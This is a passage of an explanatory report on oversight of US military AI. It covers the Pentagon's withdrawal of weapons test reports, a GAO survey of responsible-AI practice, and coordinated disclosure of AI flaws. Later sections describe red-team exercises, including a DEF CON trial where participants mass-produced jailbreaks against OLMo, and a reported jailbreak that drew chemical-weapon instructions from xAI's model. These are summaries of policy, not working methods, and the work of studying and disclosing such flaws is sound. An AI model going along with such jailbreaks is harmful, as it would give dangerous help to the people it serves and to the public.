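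DOT&E's annual reports cover weapons with and without AI. They matter for AI because more and more weapons contain it and few other official accounts describe how weapons perform. According to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, the public's main sources of unclassified information about major weapons programmes are these reports and a yearly assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

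One law requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report that is unclassified and "does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Another, from 2011, requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports that it must by law submit to Congress. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, quotes both laws and says that the withdrawal "appears to violate federal laws". The 2011 law is the more obvious obstacle, because the Pentagon could keep sending Congress an unclassified report and still break the duty to post it.

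### What happened on 30 July

On 30 July 2026 the director of DOT&E, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of its annual reports. Shortly before, anyone could read the reports on DOT&E's website, including the one for 2025. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues after an FBI background check. The Pentagon called the restriction "a proactive measure" to strengthen operational security. It said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences and critical infrastructure.

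The office removed the links to the files but did not delete them. On 17 August, anyone who knew the address or found it through a search engine could still open many of the documents on the same public website, and POGO put copies of what it could find on its own site. When Responsible Statecraft asked the department about this for *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, a Pentagon official did not deny that the old addresses worked or clarify whether future reports would appear only on the restricted site.

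Similarly, officials took the reports down after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Straits Times says the removal was "for a brief period", but other records show that it lasted most of a decade. A Pentagon spokeswoman told the Center for Public Integrity that the office had not posted the report online "since after 2001", though people could request it in print. Some people scanned the printed copies and posted them online. *DOT&E And The Internet* (Liang, September 2010) reported that the office had posted every report from 1999 to 2009.

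Administrations of both parties have also tried to restrict official reports. In 2018, POGO wrote to the test director about rumours, which his office denied, that he would issue that year's report only in classified form. Under the Biden administration, the office tried to mark its reports as controlled unclassified information but gave up after public protests. In 2026, the Pentagon used the same marking to block GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, the first time this had happened in more than 20 years. The public also lost access to the test office's reports that year.

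### How many testers are left

The office had already become much smaller. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and he expected to save more than $300 million a year.

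Published figures for the cut differ, mainly because sources count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) takes its figures from a GAO report. DefenseScoop got its figures from a defence official in 2025. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks the posts down by department, and the last row of the table below is the sum of those entries.

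| What the figure counts | Before the memo | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts, as usually reported | 126 | 30 |
| Civilian posts with someone in them (Breaking Defense) | 106 | not given |
| Civilians and military staff together (DefenseScoop; the second figure is the memo's limit) | 94 | 45 |
| Civilian posts listed in the appendix (GAO) | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 |

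A drop from 126 to 30 is 76 percent, close to the "approximately 74 percent" in the letter from Warren's office. A drop from 94 people to 45 is 52 percent, which would explain why POGO wrote that the staff had shrunk "by more than half". The appendix presumably leaves out some posts, since its entries for May 2025 add up to 37 fewer than the usual total. If its later column is right, the office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, and newspapers that still gave its size as 30 that summer were out of date.

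The sources agree that the office dropped between 90 and 100 weapons programmes from oversight, more than a third, but they give different totals. GAO's table lists 265 programmes under oversight in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the office removed 90 programmes, but in GAO's table it is the number left afterwards. POGO counts a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it used lists from other dates. Not all the programmes were dropped for lack of staff, since some had ended or merged with others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight.

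According to GAO, the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They also lost access to test data for about two months because Hegseth's order had stopped the contract of the company that managed it. Staff told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". The letter from Warren's office presents this as GAO's own conclusion, but it is the opinion of employees, who are well placed to know but also have a reason to complain because their colleagues had just lost their jobs. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect that the office would have caught before the cuts.

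Even so, the cuts may do more harm than the missing web pages. If nobody tests the targeting aid in winter, its problem with snow will not appear in the record even if the Pentagon publishes everything it has.

### The reaction in Congress

Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats on their chambers' armed services committees, wrote to Hegseth on 12 August. They asked him to reverse the cuts, restore the reports and answer 26 questions by 26 August. The last question was what analysis had led to the removal.

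Warren also accused Henninger of breaking a promise. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked whether the office's reports would inform the public as much as possible about problems with weapons. "Yes, Senator," Henninger replied. "To the maximum extent possible." Publishing the report was evidently possible, since it had been available online for years. Henninger did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

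The Pentagon does not appear to have restored the links or published an answer since. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, said the committee's Democrats would make oversight of the department their top priority, including more public testimony from senior officials. Committee staff are still negotiating the annual defence bill, and if Congress does not pass it before the new members arrive, Democratic committee leaders will start again. Congress will soon be in a better position to demand the reports, but the law of 2011 already requires the Pentagon to publish them. A second law with the same requirement might achieve little unless Congress attaches a penalty, such as withholding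 money.

### Can AI turn harmless facts into dangerous ones?

The Pentagon's argument is sound in principle, and it is an old one, although the tool it involves is new. American classification rules already let officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something that its parts do not. For example, the motorway operator's complaint about Company A's model already gives an enemy a hint about the targeting aid. The hint would be stronger if a contract notice named A as the supplier of the aid's vision model and an annual test report mentioned that testers had tried the aid only in summer, although neither document would alarm a security officer on its own.

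AI makes such combinations easier to find. If 25 annual reports each have 200 entries, there are 5,000 entries and about 12.5 million pairs. An analyst who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 100 working years, whereas a language model could make a rough first pass far sooner. But an enemy interested in one weapon has to compare only 25 entries, which make 300 pairs. The same analyst could do that in five hours, so a foreign intelligence service could have done it without AI in 2010.

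AI therefore helps an enemy most when it is used to search the whole arsenal for a common weakness, such as a component that fails in the cold in six different systems. This is the strongest version of the Pentagon's case, and it applies well to military AI because several products may contain the same general-purpose model and share its flaws.

The department has published the argument without any evidence that the danger is real. It could test this by having one team use AI and all public sources to look for weaknesses in American weapons, while another team does the same without the annual reports. People with access to the classified test results would then count each team's correct findings. If the team with the reports found twelve real weaknesses and the other found eleven, the reports would have contributed one. Without this comparison, even a dramatic list of twelve weaknesses would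 prove very little, because an enemy could have assembled most of it from budget documents, contractors' advertising and the press.

The experimenters could also repeat the search with only the older reports, since a report from 2001 may describe weapons that have since been repaired, rebuilt or scrapped. If the useful findings all came from the last few years, there would be no security reason to hide the older reports. The results might have to be secret, but the Pentagon could say that it had run such a test and brief the committees on it. It has not said so publicly, though the Warren–Norcross question about its analysis gave it an opportunity to.

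Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional and GAO analyst, told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had "already been defanged for the most part" and no longer let readers tell good weapons from bad. If he is right, the reports contain fewer weaknesses for an enemy's AI to combine, which also weakens the Pentagon's case, but the public would lose less without them.

Withdrawing the reports that were already online can do very little to keep them from enemies. POGO has copies, the Pentagon's own server was still supplying them in August, and any competent intelligence service would have downloaded them long ago. A militia with no archive of its own may find them slightly harder to locate, but the added risk from disclosure (q in the earlier calculation) has already been incurred. If the office never posts its next report, however, an enemy will have to steal it. The Pentagon's reason would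 therefore support a delay or a few redactions in new reports much better than it supports hiding old ones.

### Who loses access

Soldiers should still be able to read the reports, because the Common Access Card is the standard identity card for serving personnel. A sergeant who knows where to look could learn that her vehicle failed its tests. Contractors who hold the card can also read the reports, and the Pentagon says that access is "not restricted for defence partners". A company could therefore read about its own weapon's poor results even though the taxpayers who funded the weapon could not.

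The loss to soldiers is indirect, because the office cannot repair anything itself. A bad result leads to a repair only if somebody with money or authority insists on one, and publication lets journalists, families and rival engineers press for it too. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the military testers ultimately answer to their own service, whose leaders want weapons in the field quickly. Those leaders can more easily ignore a report that stays inside the department.

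The law still entitles Congress to the annual report, so POGO's *Administration’s Attacks on Pentagon Oversight Will Enable Wasteful Spending and Endanger Troops* overstates the effect when it says the removal keeps lawmakers "in the dark". Lawmakers mostly lose help in understanding the report. Few members can judge for themselves whether a failed radar test is serious, and the outside specialists they rely on now have no official way to read it. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times that Congress would have much less information about how to buy systems such as the Golden Dome missile defence. He may be overstating the effect on committee members, who can ask for the documents, but the effect on everyone who advises or lobbies them is clearer.

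Grazier went further and called the secrecy "proof positive" that American weapons are "garbage". The secrecy doesn't prove that, because an office might hide good results from a rival as readily as bad ones. Outsiders need to see the tests to tell which it is hiding.

### What ten officials told the auditors

Auditors can also make failures public, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can get answers that a journalist cannot. On 14 October 2026, GAO published a study of how the Pentagon applies its "responsible AI" principles. These include six tenets from a 2021 memo, which call for measures such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the study, told NPR that the memo indicates what the department should do but is not a formal instruction.

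GAO surveyed ten officials about ten AI projects, which do such things as identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results:

- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets.
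- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and Czyz noted that some were at an early stage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) describes the same survey as covering ten components of the department and ten selected projects. The two descriptions are consistent if one official answered for each component.

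Ten answers are too few to establish how common a problem is among the more than 300 AI projects that NPR says the Pentagon is building. If the ten were a random sample, the three unsure officials would suggest a share of about 7 to 65 percent across all projects, the same range as for the engineer's three errors in ten photographs. The six who named risks would suggest a share of about 26 to 88 percent. But the projects may not have been a random sample. If GAO took one from each component, a small agency counted as much as the Army, so even these ranges may be too narrow.

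The survey is better evidence that a problem exists. The people who answered were involved in building the systems, and three of them could not say whether anyone would monitor the systems in the field. Even one such answer shows that not every project has a known monitoring plan. The three systems may still be monitored, since another office may have a plan that the official has not seen. For a prototype years from use, "don't know" may be the honest answer.

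The six officials who named risks may have given the more reassuring answer. Every system has risks in operation, and a team that has identified some has at least looked for them. The other four teams may have built safer systems or done less testing. Readers cannot tell which from the counts, because they don't include what the risks were, how serious they were or whether anyone had reduced them.

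GAO's findings about the organisation are more reliable, because auditors can count posts and meetings without sampling. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI strategy were incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. Its working council, where components are supposed to discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap. Six of the ten components said that sharing resources and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

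The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR, and officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. In September, three Democratic senators, including Jack Reed, who is now in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, had complained that the department was putting speed ahead of "effective governance". Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

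How quickly a system is fielded affects what an auditor can later find. If nobody monitors the system in use, there will be no record of its errors, in snow for example, for GAO to request, an insider to leak or a future annual report to include.

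## Coordinated disclosure, from software bugs to AI flaws

Audits, leaks and accidents reveal some failures of military AI, but unreliably. Computer security has a more orderly method called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it and publishes it after an agreed delay. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has arranged such disclosures since 1988, according to its *CVD Guide*. The method was developed for products that anyone can buy and bugs that a programmer can patch, so parts of it fit military AI badly.

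### From private report to publication

A typical case, based on the phases in CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, goes like this:

1. A finder discovers a flaw. She needs a copy of the product, or at least a way to reach it over the internet.
2. She reports the flaw privately to the vendor and explains how to reproduce it. She needs an address to write to and, ideally, a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish or sue people who report flaws in good faith.
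3. The vendor checks the report and decides how urgent it is, a step known as triage. Vendor and finder have to agree on what counts as a failure.
4. A coordinator such as CERT/CC steps in if the vendor does not answer or if several vendors have the same flaw. It has to know which companies to contact.
5. Everyone involved agrees to an embargo, a period of silence. This works only if nobody leaks the flaw and no attacker finds it in the meantime.
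6. The vendor writes and tests a patch, or at least a workaround.
7. The vendor or coordinator gives the flaw a number in a public catalogue, usually Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The product needs a recognisable name and version.
8. Finder and vendor publish, and users install the patch. The assumption is that users will act on the news before many attackers do.

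CERT/CC warns that an embargo is more likely to leak with every extra party and every extra month. Suppose, for illustration, that each party has a 1 percent chance of leaking the flaw in any month. A three-month embargo among five parties would then have a 14 percent chance of leaking, while a six-month embargo among 20 parties would have a 70 percent chance. Communication also gets harder with more parties. Twenty parties need 190 channels if they all talk to each other directly, but only 20 if they communicate through a coordinator.

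### Why finders set deadlines

A vendor that can delay publication forever has little reason to hurry. Finders therefore often announce at the start that they will publish after a fixed time, commonly 90 days. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how researchers found an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, told OpenAI privately and published only when the 90 days were up.

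A simple inequality shows where the finder's leverage comes from. Let c be what a prompt repair costs the vendor, d the loss it would suffer if the finder published an unrepaired flaw, and p the probability, in the vendor's eyes, that she really would publish. The vendor has a financial reason to repair the flaw in time if

p × d > c

If the repair costs $2 million and publication would cost the vendor $5 million, p has to exceed 40 percent. A permanent confidentiality agreement lowers p by making the finder's threat to publish less believable, as does the prospect of prison for revealing classified information. If publication might get people killed, her conscience lowers p too, because the vendor can probably guess that she would hesitate.

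The threat to publish also works partly by putting other people at risk. CERT/CC cautions that telling the public about a problem without saying what to do about it can give attackers the advantage. Finders accept this risk with ordinary software because a patch usually arrives in time, but a fix for a learned model may not.

### The Pentagon already does some of this

In spring 2016 the Pentagon invited hackers to attack some of its public websites in an event called Hack the Pentagon. More than 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 vulnerabilities that qualified for payment. That November the department opened a permanent vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports all year but does not normally pay for them. In 2021 it widened the programme from websites to all of its publicly accessible information systems. By March 2024 its Cyber Crime Center, which runs the programme,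 had processed 50,000 reports, or about 19 a day. Many will have been duplicates or mistakes, so the total is a better measure of how much the programme is used than of how many flaws it has found.

The department tried the same thing with its contractors in a 12-month pilot that began in April 2021. Forty-one companies eventually took part. Outsiders sent 1,015 reports, and reviewers judged 401 valid and worth acting on. The Pentagon made the scheme permanent in 2024, but contractors choose whether to join. Cattell and colleagues note that civilian agencies and many federal IT contractors, by contrast, must have disclosure policies.

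The Pentagon promises not to take legal action against researchers who report flaws privately and follow its rules, but those rules forbid them to publish details without its written permission. If the Pentagon ignores a report, the researcher therefore cannot press for a repair by setting a deadline for publication without giving up this safe harbour. The restriction may be sensible for an army, but it means that somebody else has to make sure flaws are fixed.

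The other limit is access, because an outsider can probe a public Pentagon website but cannot query Maven on a classified network. Vetting outsiders can partly solve this. In August 2019 the Air Force let seven vetted hackers attack a data-transfer unit from an F-15 fighter, and they found serious vulnerabilities. A similar event can cover a targeting aid, but seven people working for a few days will probably not think to test it with photographs of heating-oil trucks.

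The Pentagon has also asked crowds to test language models. In January 2024 it opened the first of two "AI bias bounties", offering members of the public money for finding biased output from chatbots. No detailed results appear to be public. In January 2025 it reported on an exercise in military medicine, run with the non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts compared how three popular language models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions. The participants recorded more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, but the total does not show how many were serious or how many described the same fault.

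The medical exercise is closer than the website programme to what the targeting aid needs. Its testers knew the work the model was supposed to do, so they could recognise a dangerous answer that would look fine to a hacker. But it was an organised event, and a nurse who notices a new fault a year later needs somewhere to report it. Dempsey and Grotto recommend that federal cybersecurity programmes expressly cover AI vulnerabilities, which would at least make it clear that she can use the existing channel.

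### Deciding what counts as a flaw

Triage is harder for a learned model because a single mistake is weak evidence of a flaw. Cattell and colleagues propose Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, a version of coordinated disclosure in which each report is judged against what the vendor has promised.

The vendor would record these promises on an extended model card, a document that describes a model. The card would state the model's intent (its purpose and how well it should perform) and its scope (what it is not designed to do and which known problems the vendor will not fix soon). In one invented example, a vendor lists a false negative rate of 0.1 for its malware detector. It has promised to catch 90 percent of malicious programs, so a single missed program does not break the promise.

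A user who sees unexpected behaviour submits the inputs and outputs that he thinks violate the card. The vendor checks that the samples show the problem, then decides whether the behaviour violates the intent and is within scope. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can examine confidential data that the vendor withholds from the user, so the two sides can settle their disagreement without a public dispute. After the vendor accepts a report, a computer stores the samples and reruns them on later versions, because retraining can bring back an old fault.

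Suppose Company A promises in its card that the model will mistake no more than 5 percent of civilian tankers for military ones in any weather. The motorway operator collects 100 photographs of civilian tankers in snow, and the model gets seven wrong. This is weak evidence that the error rate in snow is above 5 percent, since a model with an error rate of exactly 5 percent would make seven or more mistakes in about 23 percent of such tests. Twelve mistakes would be much stronger evidence, since that model would make twelve or more in only about 0.4 percent of tests. Company A could still object that the operator had chosen photographs that looked wrong, and the panel could then ask the company for its own winter results.

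The vendor writes the card, which is an obvious weakness. If A adds "not for use in snow", the snow problem is no longer a reportable flaw under this definition, even though the model is no better. The exclusion is still valuable if the army reads it, because it gives the same warning the engineer wanted to send. Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common use" clause, which would bring a use within scope once enough customers adopted it. This clause helps with popular civilian uses, but nobody outside the government can count how many units use a secret targeting aid.

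*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. In it, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and in its safety filter. They submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

Most reports failed the first stage of review, usually because they showed one bad answer rather than a systematic fault. The judges then offered $50 for interesting single examples and $500 for evidence of a wider pattern. Participants soon found they could mass-produce single jailbreaks, so the judges stopped paying $50 for those at the end of the first day. One security engineer complained about each change but learned to build better cases and earned $2,350. The judges thought he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

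The developers often responded to a report by changing the card. After another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, they added a statement that users should not rely on the model for this purpose. While reviewing the reports, the developers also discovered that they had connected the safety filter more permissively than they intended, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could not have seen this from the outside. Company B's targeting aid could have a similar fault, caused by a bad setting in the product around A's model, even if nothing is wrong with the model itself.

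The trial provides less evidence about the independent panel, the boldest part of the proposal. Staff from the Allen Institute and its partners in the safety programme judged the reports, and volunteers spoke on participants' behalf. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders could settle a dispute over a vendor's confidential test data, let alone over classified data. Handling 200 reports on one model also took a room full of specialists. McGregor and colleagues compare each review to a small peer review, and advise organisations to consider prohibiting any use they lack the experts to judge.

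### One flaw, several developers

Coordinated Flaw Disclosure concentrates on one vendor and its card. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that gives more weight to transferable flaws, which affect models from several developers. Today, a researcher who finds such a flaw often tells only one developer, and the others never hear of it.

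The proposal has three parts. Finders would fill in a standard report that covers the system, the time, the policy the flaw violates, how to reproduce it and how often the bad output appears. Developers would run reporting programmes that accept safety problems as well as security bugs, let people report anonymously and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including data suppliers, model developers, companies that build on the models, and government agencies. It would also set the delay before publication and decide on requests to extend it.

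In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a working version of the reporting form, a website that turns a finder's answers into a machine-readable report and suggests where to send it. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, nine provided for public disclosure, and eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could well have the same fault.

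The site was still a demonstration when it opened in July. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) acknowledge in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them. One of these is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review the report with the university's AI security team and, if they find it valid, contact affected developers and the integrators that use their models. They can also issue CVE numbers.

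This could help with the snow problem if the motorway operator reports it, since CERT/CC might ask other makers of vision models to test theirs in snow. But a flaw would most likely spread from A's model to B's aid through fine-tuning or shared training data, and Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread in those ways for future work. They also warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. FLARE-AI avoids keeping one by not storing reports on its own servers, but the recipients do store them, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to steal a full list of military suppliers' unrepaired flaws.

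### What AI vendors accept

A finder following the procedure needs a vendor that will read her report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 AI vendors to find out how many would. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines, and then sorted the vendors into three groups.

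| Group | What the vendors do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46 vendors, 17%) | Encourage AI reports and explain in detail what they want | 9 |
| | Add AI products or AI flaws to an ordinary policy | 29 |
| | Send AI reports to a separate channel that pays nothing | 8 |
| Silent (115 vendors, 44%) | Have a policy that does not mention AI | 66 |
| | Do not mention AI, but use a bounty platform whose form does | 49 |
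| Restrictive (103 vendors, 39%) | Have no reporting channel that the researchers could find | 96 |
| | Refuse reports about AI | 7 |

The label "restrictive" makes the last group sound more hostile than it is, because 96 of the 103 had no reporting channel. Some are probably young companies that have not set one up yet. Silent vendors may accept AI reports in practice, as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has done. The developers of the underlying models did best, with only 8 percent lacking a channel, compared with 68 percent of the companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

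Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of stolen data than of wrong answers. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of the ten that mentioned copying a model accepted reports of that. Only three of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports of hallucinations. A blind spot such as the snow problem does not clearly fit any of these categories, but it resembles a hallucination more than a break-in because the model is wrong without any attacker. Many vendors would therefore probably reject a report of it.

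The survey covers public policies in the civilian market. A company that sells only targeting software to the Pentagon is unlikely to appear on Gartner's lists, and it may have an effective private channel to its customer. Piao and colleagues also could not see private bounty programmes. Still, the figures matter to the military because its integrators build on commercial models, and a civilian user may be the first to notice a fault in one of those models.

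### The dispute over jailbreaks

The sharpest complaints about this system concern jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave, who have both found jailbreaks and whose organisations study AI safety, set out three of these complaints in AI Frontiers in August 2026.

They write that many developers offer no proper way to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google's chatbot lets users mark a response as unsafe, but the form has no place to describe the method that produced it.

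Where a channel exists, it often comes with a confidentiality agreement with no end date. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants may not reveal them without permission, and Anthropic's rule covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. A finder may also be unable to warn a second developer or a government. If she discovered that her jailbreak worked on the version of ChatGPT that soldiers use on GenAI.mil, she might need OpenAI's consent before telling the Pentagon.

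This seems to conflict with Longpre and colleagues, who list the main OpenAI and Anthropic programmes among those that provide for public disclosure. The difference is probably that those programmes handle ordinary security bugs, while the weapons bounties have stricter terms.

The third complaint is that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, usually by unpublished criteria. A developer that advertises strong safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria, appeals to an independent expert, and narrower confidentiality agreements. The agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but finders could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the fault or a reasonable time had passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected developers.

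Developers have reasonable answers to some of this. Publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions out of a model is dangerous before the flaw is repaired, and a strict agreement is the simplest way to prevent it. Google argues in its disclosure policy, quoted by Piao and colleagues, that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that completely preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI has argued that faults of this kind do not suit a bug bounty because engineers cannot fix them one by one. The DEF CON judges, who wanted to encourage reports, also had to stop paying for individual jailbreaks after a day.

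These answers justify an embargo, a higher standard of evidence and a separate channel, but not an automated reply to a report about chemical weapons or silence about a fault the developer has already repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs always take long, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They have an interest in better terms for people who do the same work, but they quote the companies' own rules in their account of the agreements.

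Anthropic has offered looser terms for jailbreaks related to hacking. After the American government cut off access to its model Claude Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak of this kind, the company opened a reporting channel that requires no confidentiality agreement. The channel pays nothing, but finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers about the same jailbreak. Anthropic also published a scale for grading such jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between this channel and the weapons bounty to outside pressure rather than the size of the risk. If they are right, a customer as large as the Pentagon could probably get similar terms by asking.

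### The heating-oil trucks under embargo

Suppose the motorway operator reports the snow problem privately to Company A instead of complaining on a forum. The early steps work well. A can reproduce the fault on winter photographs, measure the error rate and give the fault an ID number. The operator did not need access to the targeting aid, because it found the same flaw in the commercial product. Nobody outside the military could have found a flaw that B introduced when it tuned the model.

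The first difficulty is warning other users. A can tell B, B can tell the Pentagon, and the Pentagon can tell the units, so no single party needs a full list of users. But if each of these three handovers has a 90 percent chance of happening before the embargo ends, the units have only a 73 percent chance of being warned in time. Neither A nor a civilian coordinator can check whether the warning arrived, because the names of the units are secret. With ordinary software, a coordinator at least knows that anyone can read the advisory.

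A full repair may not be ready before the embargo ends either, partly because the government has to approve a retrained model. But the army doesn't have to wait for A before ordering its units not to trust vehicle labels in snow.

When the 90 days run out, the operator sees a fault in traffic-counting software and no reason to keep quiet about it. A could ask for another year, but the operator would want to know why, and an honest answer would reveal that the military uses the model. Even a vague answer about "sensitive customers" would reveal a good deal. A coordinator that both sides trusted could confirm that A's reason was sound without revealing it. CERT/CC is a plausible candidate because it belongs to a research institute that the Pentagon sponsors, although some finders may distrust it for that reason.

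Some flaws may not be safe to publish until the army retires the system, and a finder who has promised to wait that long can no longer press for a fix by threatening to publish.

Most of the procedure can work without publication. The Pentagon can still offer a private channel and a safe harbour, ask for evidence that others can reproduce, judge it against written promises about performance, and give each flaw a number in a catalogue that only cleared people can read. It can also keep the deadline, provided that something other than publication happens when it passes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, sets deadlines that don't depend on telling the public. Since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The law exempts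 products made exclusively for defence, and it would not cover the snow problem until somebody exploited it.

A military version of coordinated disclosure might send a report that goes unanswered for 90 days to an official outside the programme. That official would need the power to stop a payment or suspend the system, since otherwise the supplier would have no more reason to hurry than before.

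## Exchanges of flaw information between AI companies and governments

Coordinated disclosure handles one flaw at a time and usually ends in publication. An exchange is a standing group whose members warn each other privately, and the warnings may never become public. Company A could use one to tell its competitors to test their vision models on tankers in snow. The United States has several exchanges that cover AI and plans for another, but they mostly deal with attacks rather than models that fail without being attacked. There is little public evidence of what their members have told each other.

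### How a members-only exchange works

American companies share many computer security warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which the Clinton administration began to encourage in 1998. Most centres serve a single industry, such as banking or health care. To join, a company usually has to show that it belongs to the industry, pay a fee and agree to keep other members' reports confidential. A member that notices an attack or a flaw reports it to the centre's staff, who can remove the member's name before passing the report on.

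Senders mark each report to show how far recipients may pass it on. Most exchanges use the Traffic Light Protocol, which has five markings:

| Marking | Who may see the report |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients of the organisation who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
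| Clear | Anyone |

If Company A marks its snow warning amber, Company B may share it with its client, the Pentagon. If A marks it amber+strict, B may use the warning to test its own targeting aid but may not pass it to the Pentagon. The markings aren't legally binding, so a member that ignores them mainly risks losing the other members' trust. They also don't replace classification, so an exchange with uncleared members can't circulate a secret test report.

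Removing the sender's name from a report hides its identity well in an exchange with thousands of banks but poorly in one with six AI developers. Each recipient knows that it did not send the report, so only five candidates remain, and a detail about the product may identify the sender. The exchange's staff can protect the sender better by describing a test that every member should run than by describing the model that failed it.

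### The law that protects members

Lawyers worry that if competitors discuss their products' weaknesses, someone might accuse the companies of collusion, use a report against them in court or request it from an agency that received it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of this risk. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies sharing information under the act are exempt from antitrust liability and keep their trade secret protection and legal privilege, and that the information is exempt from freedom of information laws. The act also restricts federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity purposes.

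The act is in force until 11 December 2026. It lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress restored it six weeks later. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that it lapsed again briefly in early 2026 before Congress extended it to September and then to December. The House's version of the annual defence bill would keep it until 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, has held up a long renewal because he wants to address free speech concerns. Reports that companies made while the act was in force stay protected after it expires, so a lapse mainly discourages new ones.

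For learned models, the act's coverage is a bigger problem than its expiry date. The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A vulnerability counts as an indicator if it could help someone defeat a security control, such as a password check. A hidden instruction that makes a language model leak documents probably qualifies. It is doubtful that a pattern painted on a truck does, because nobody has broken into a computer. The snow problem almost certainly doesn't qualify, because it needs no attacker.

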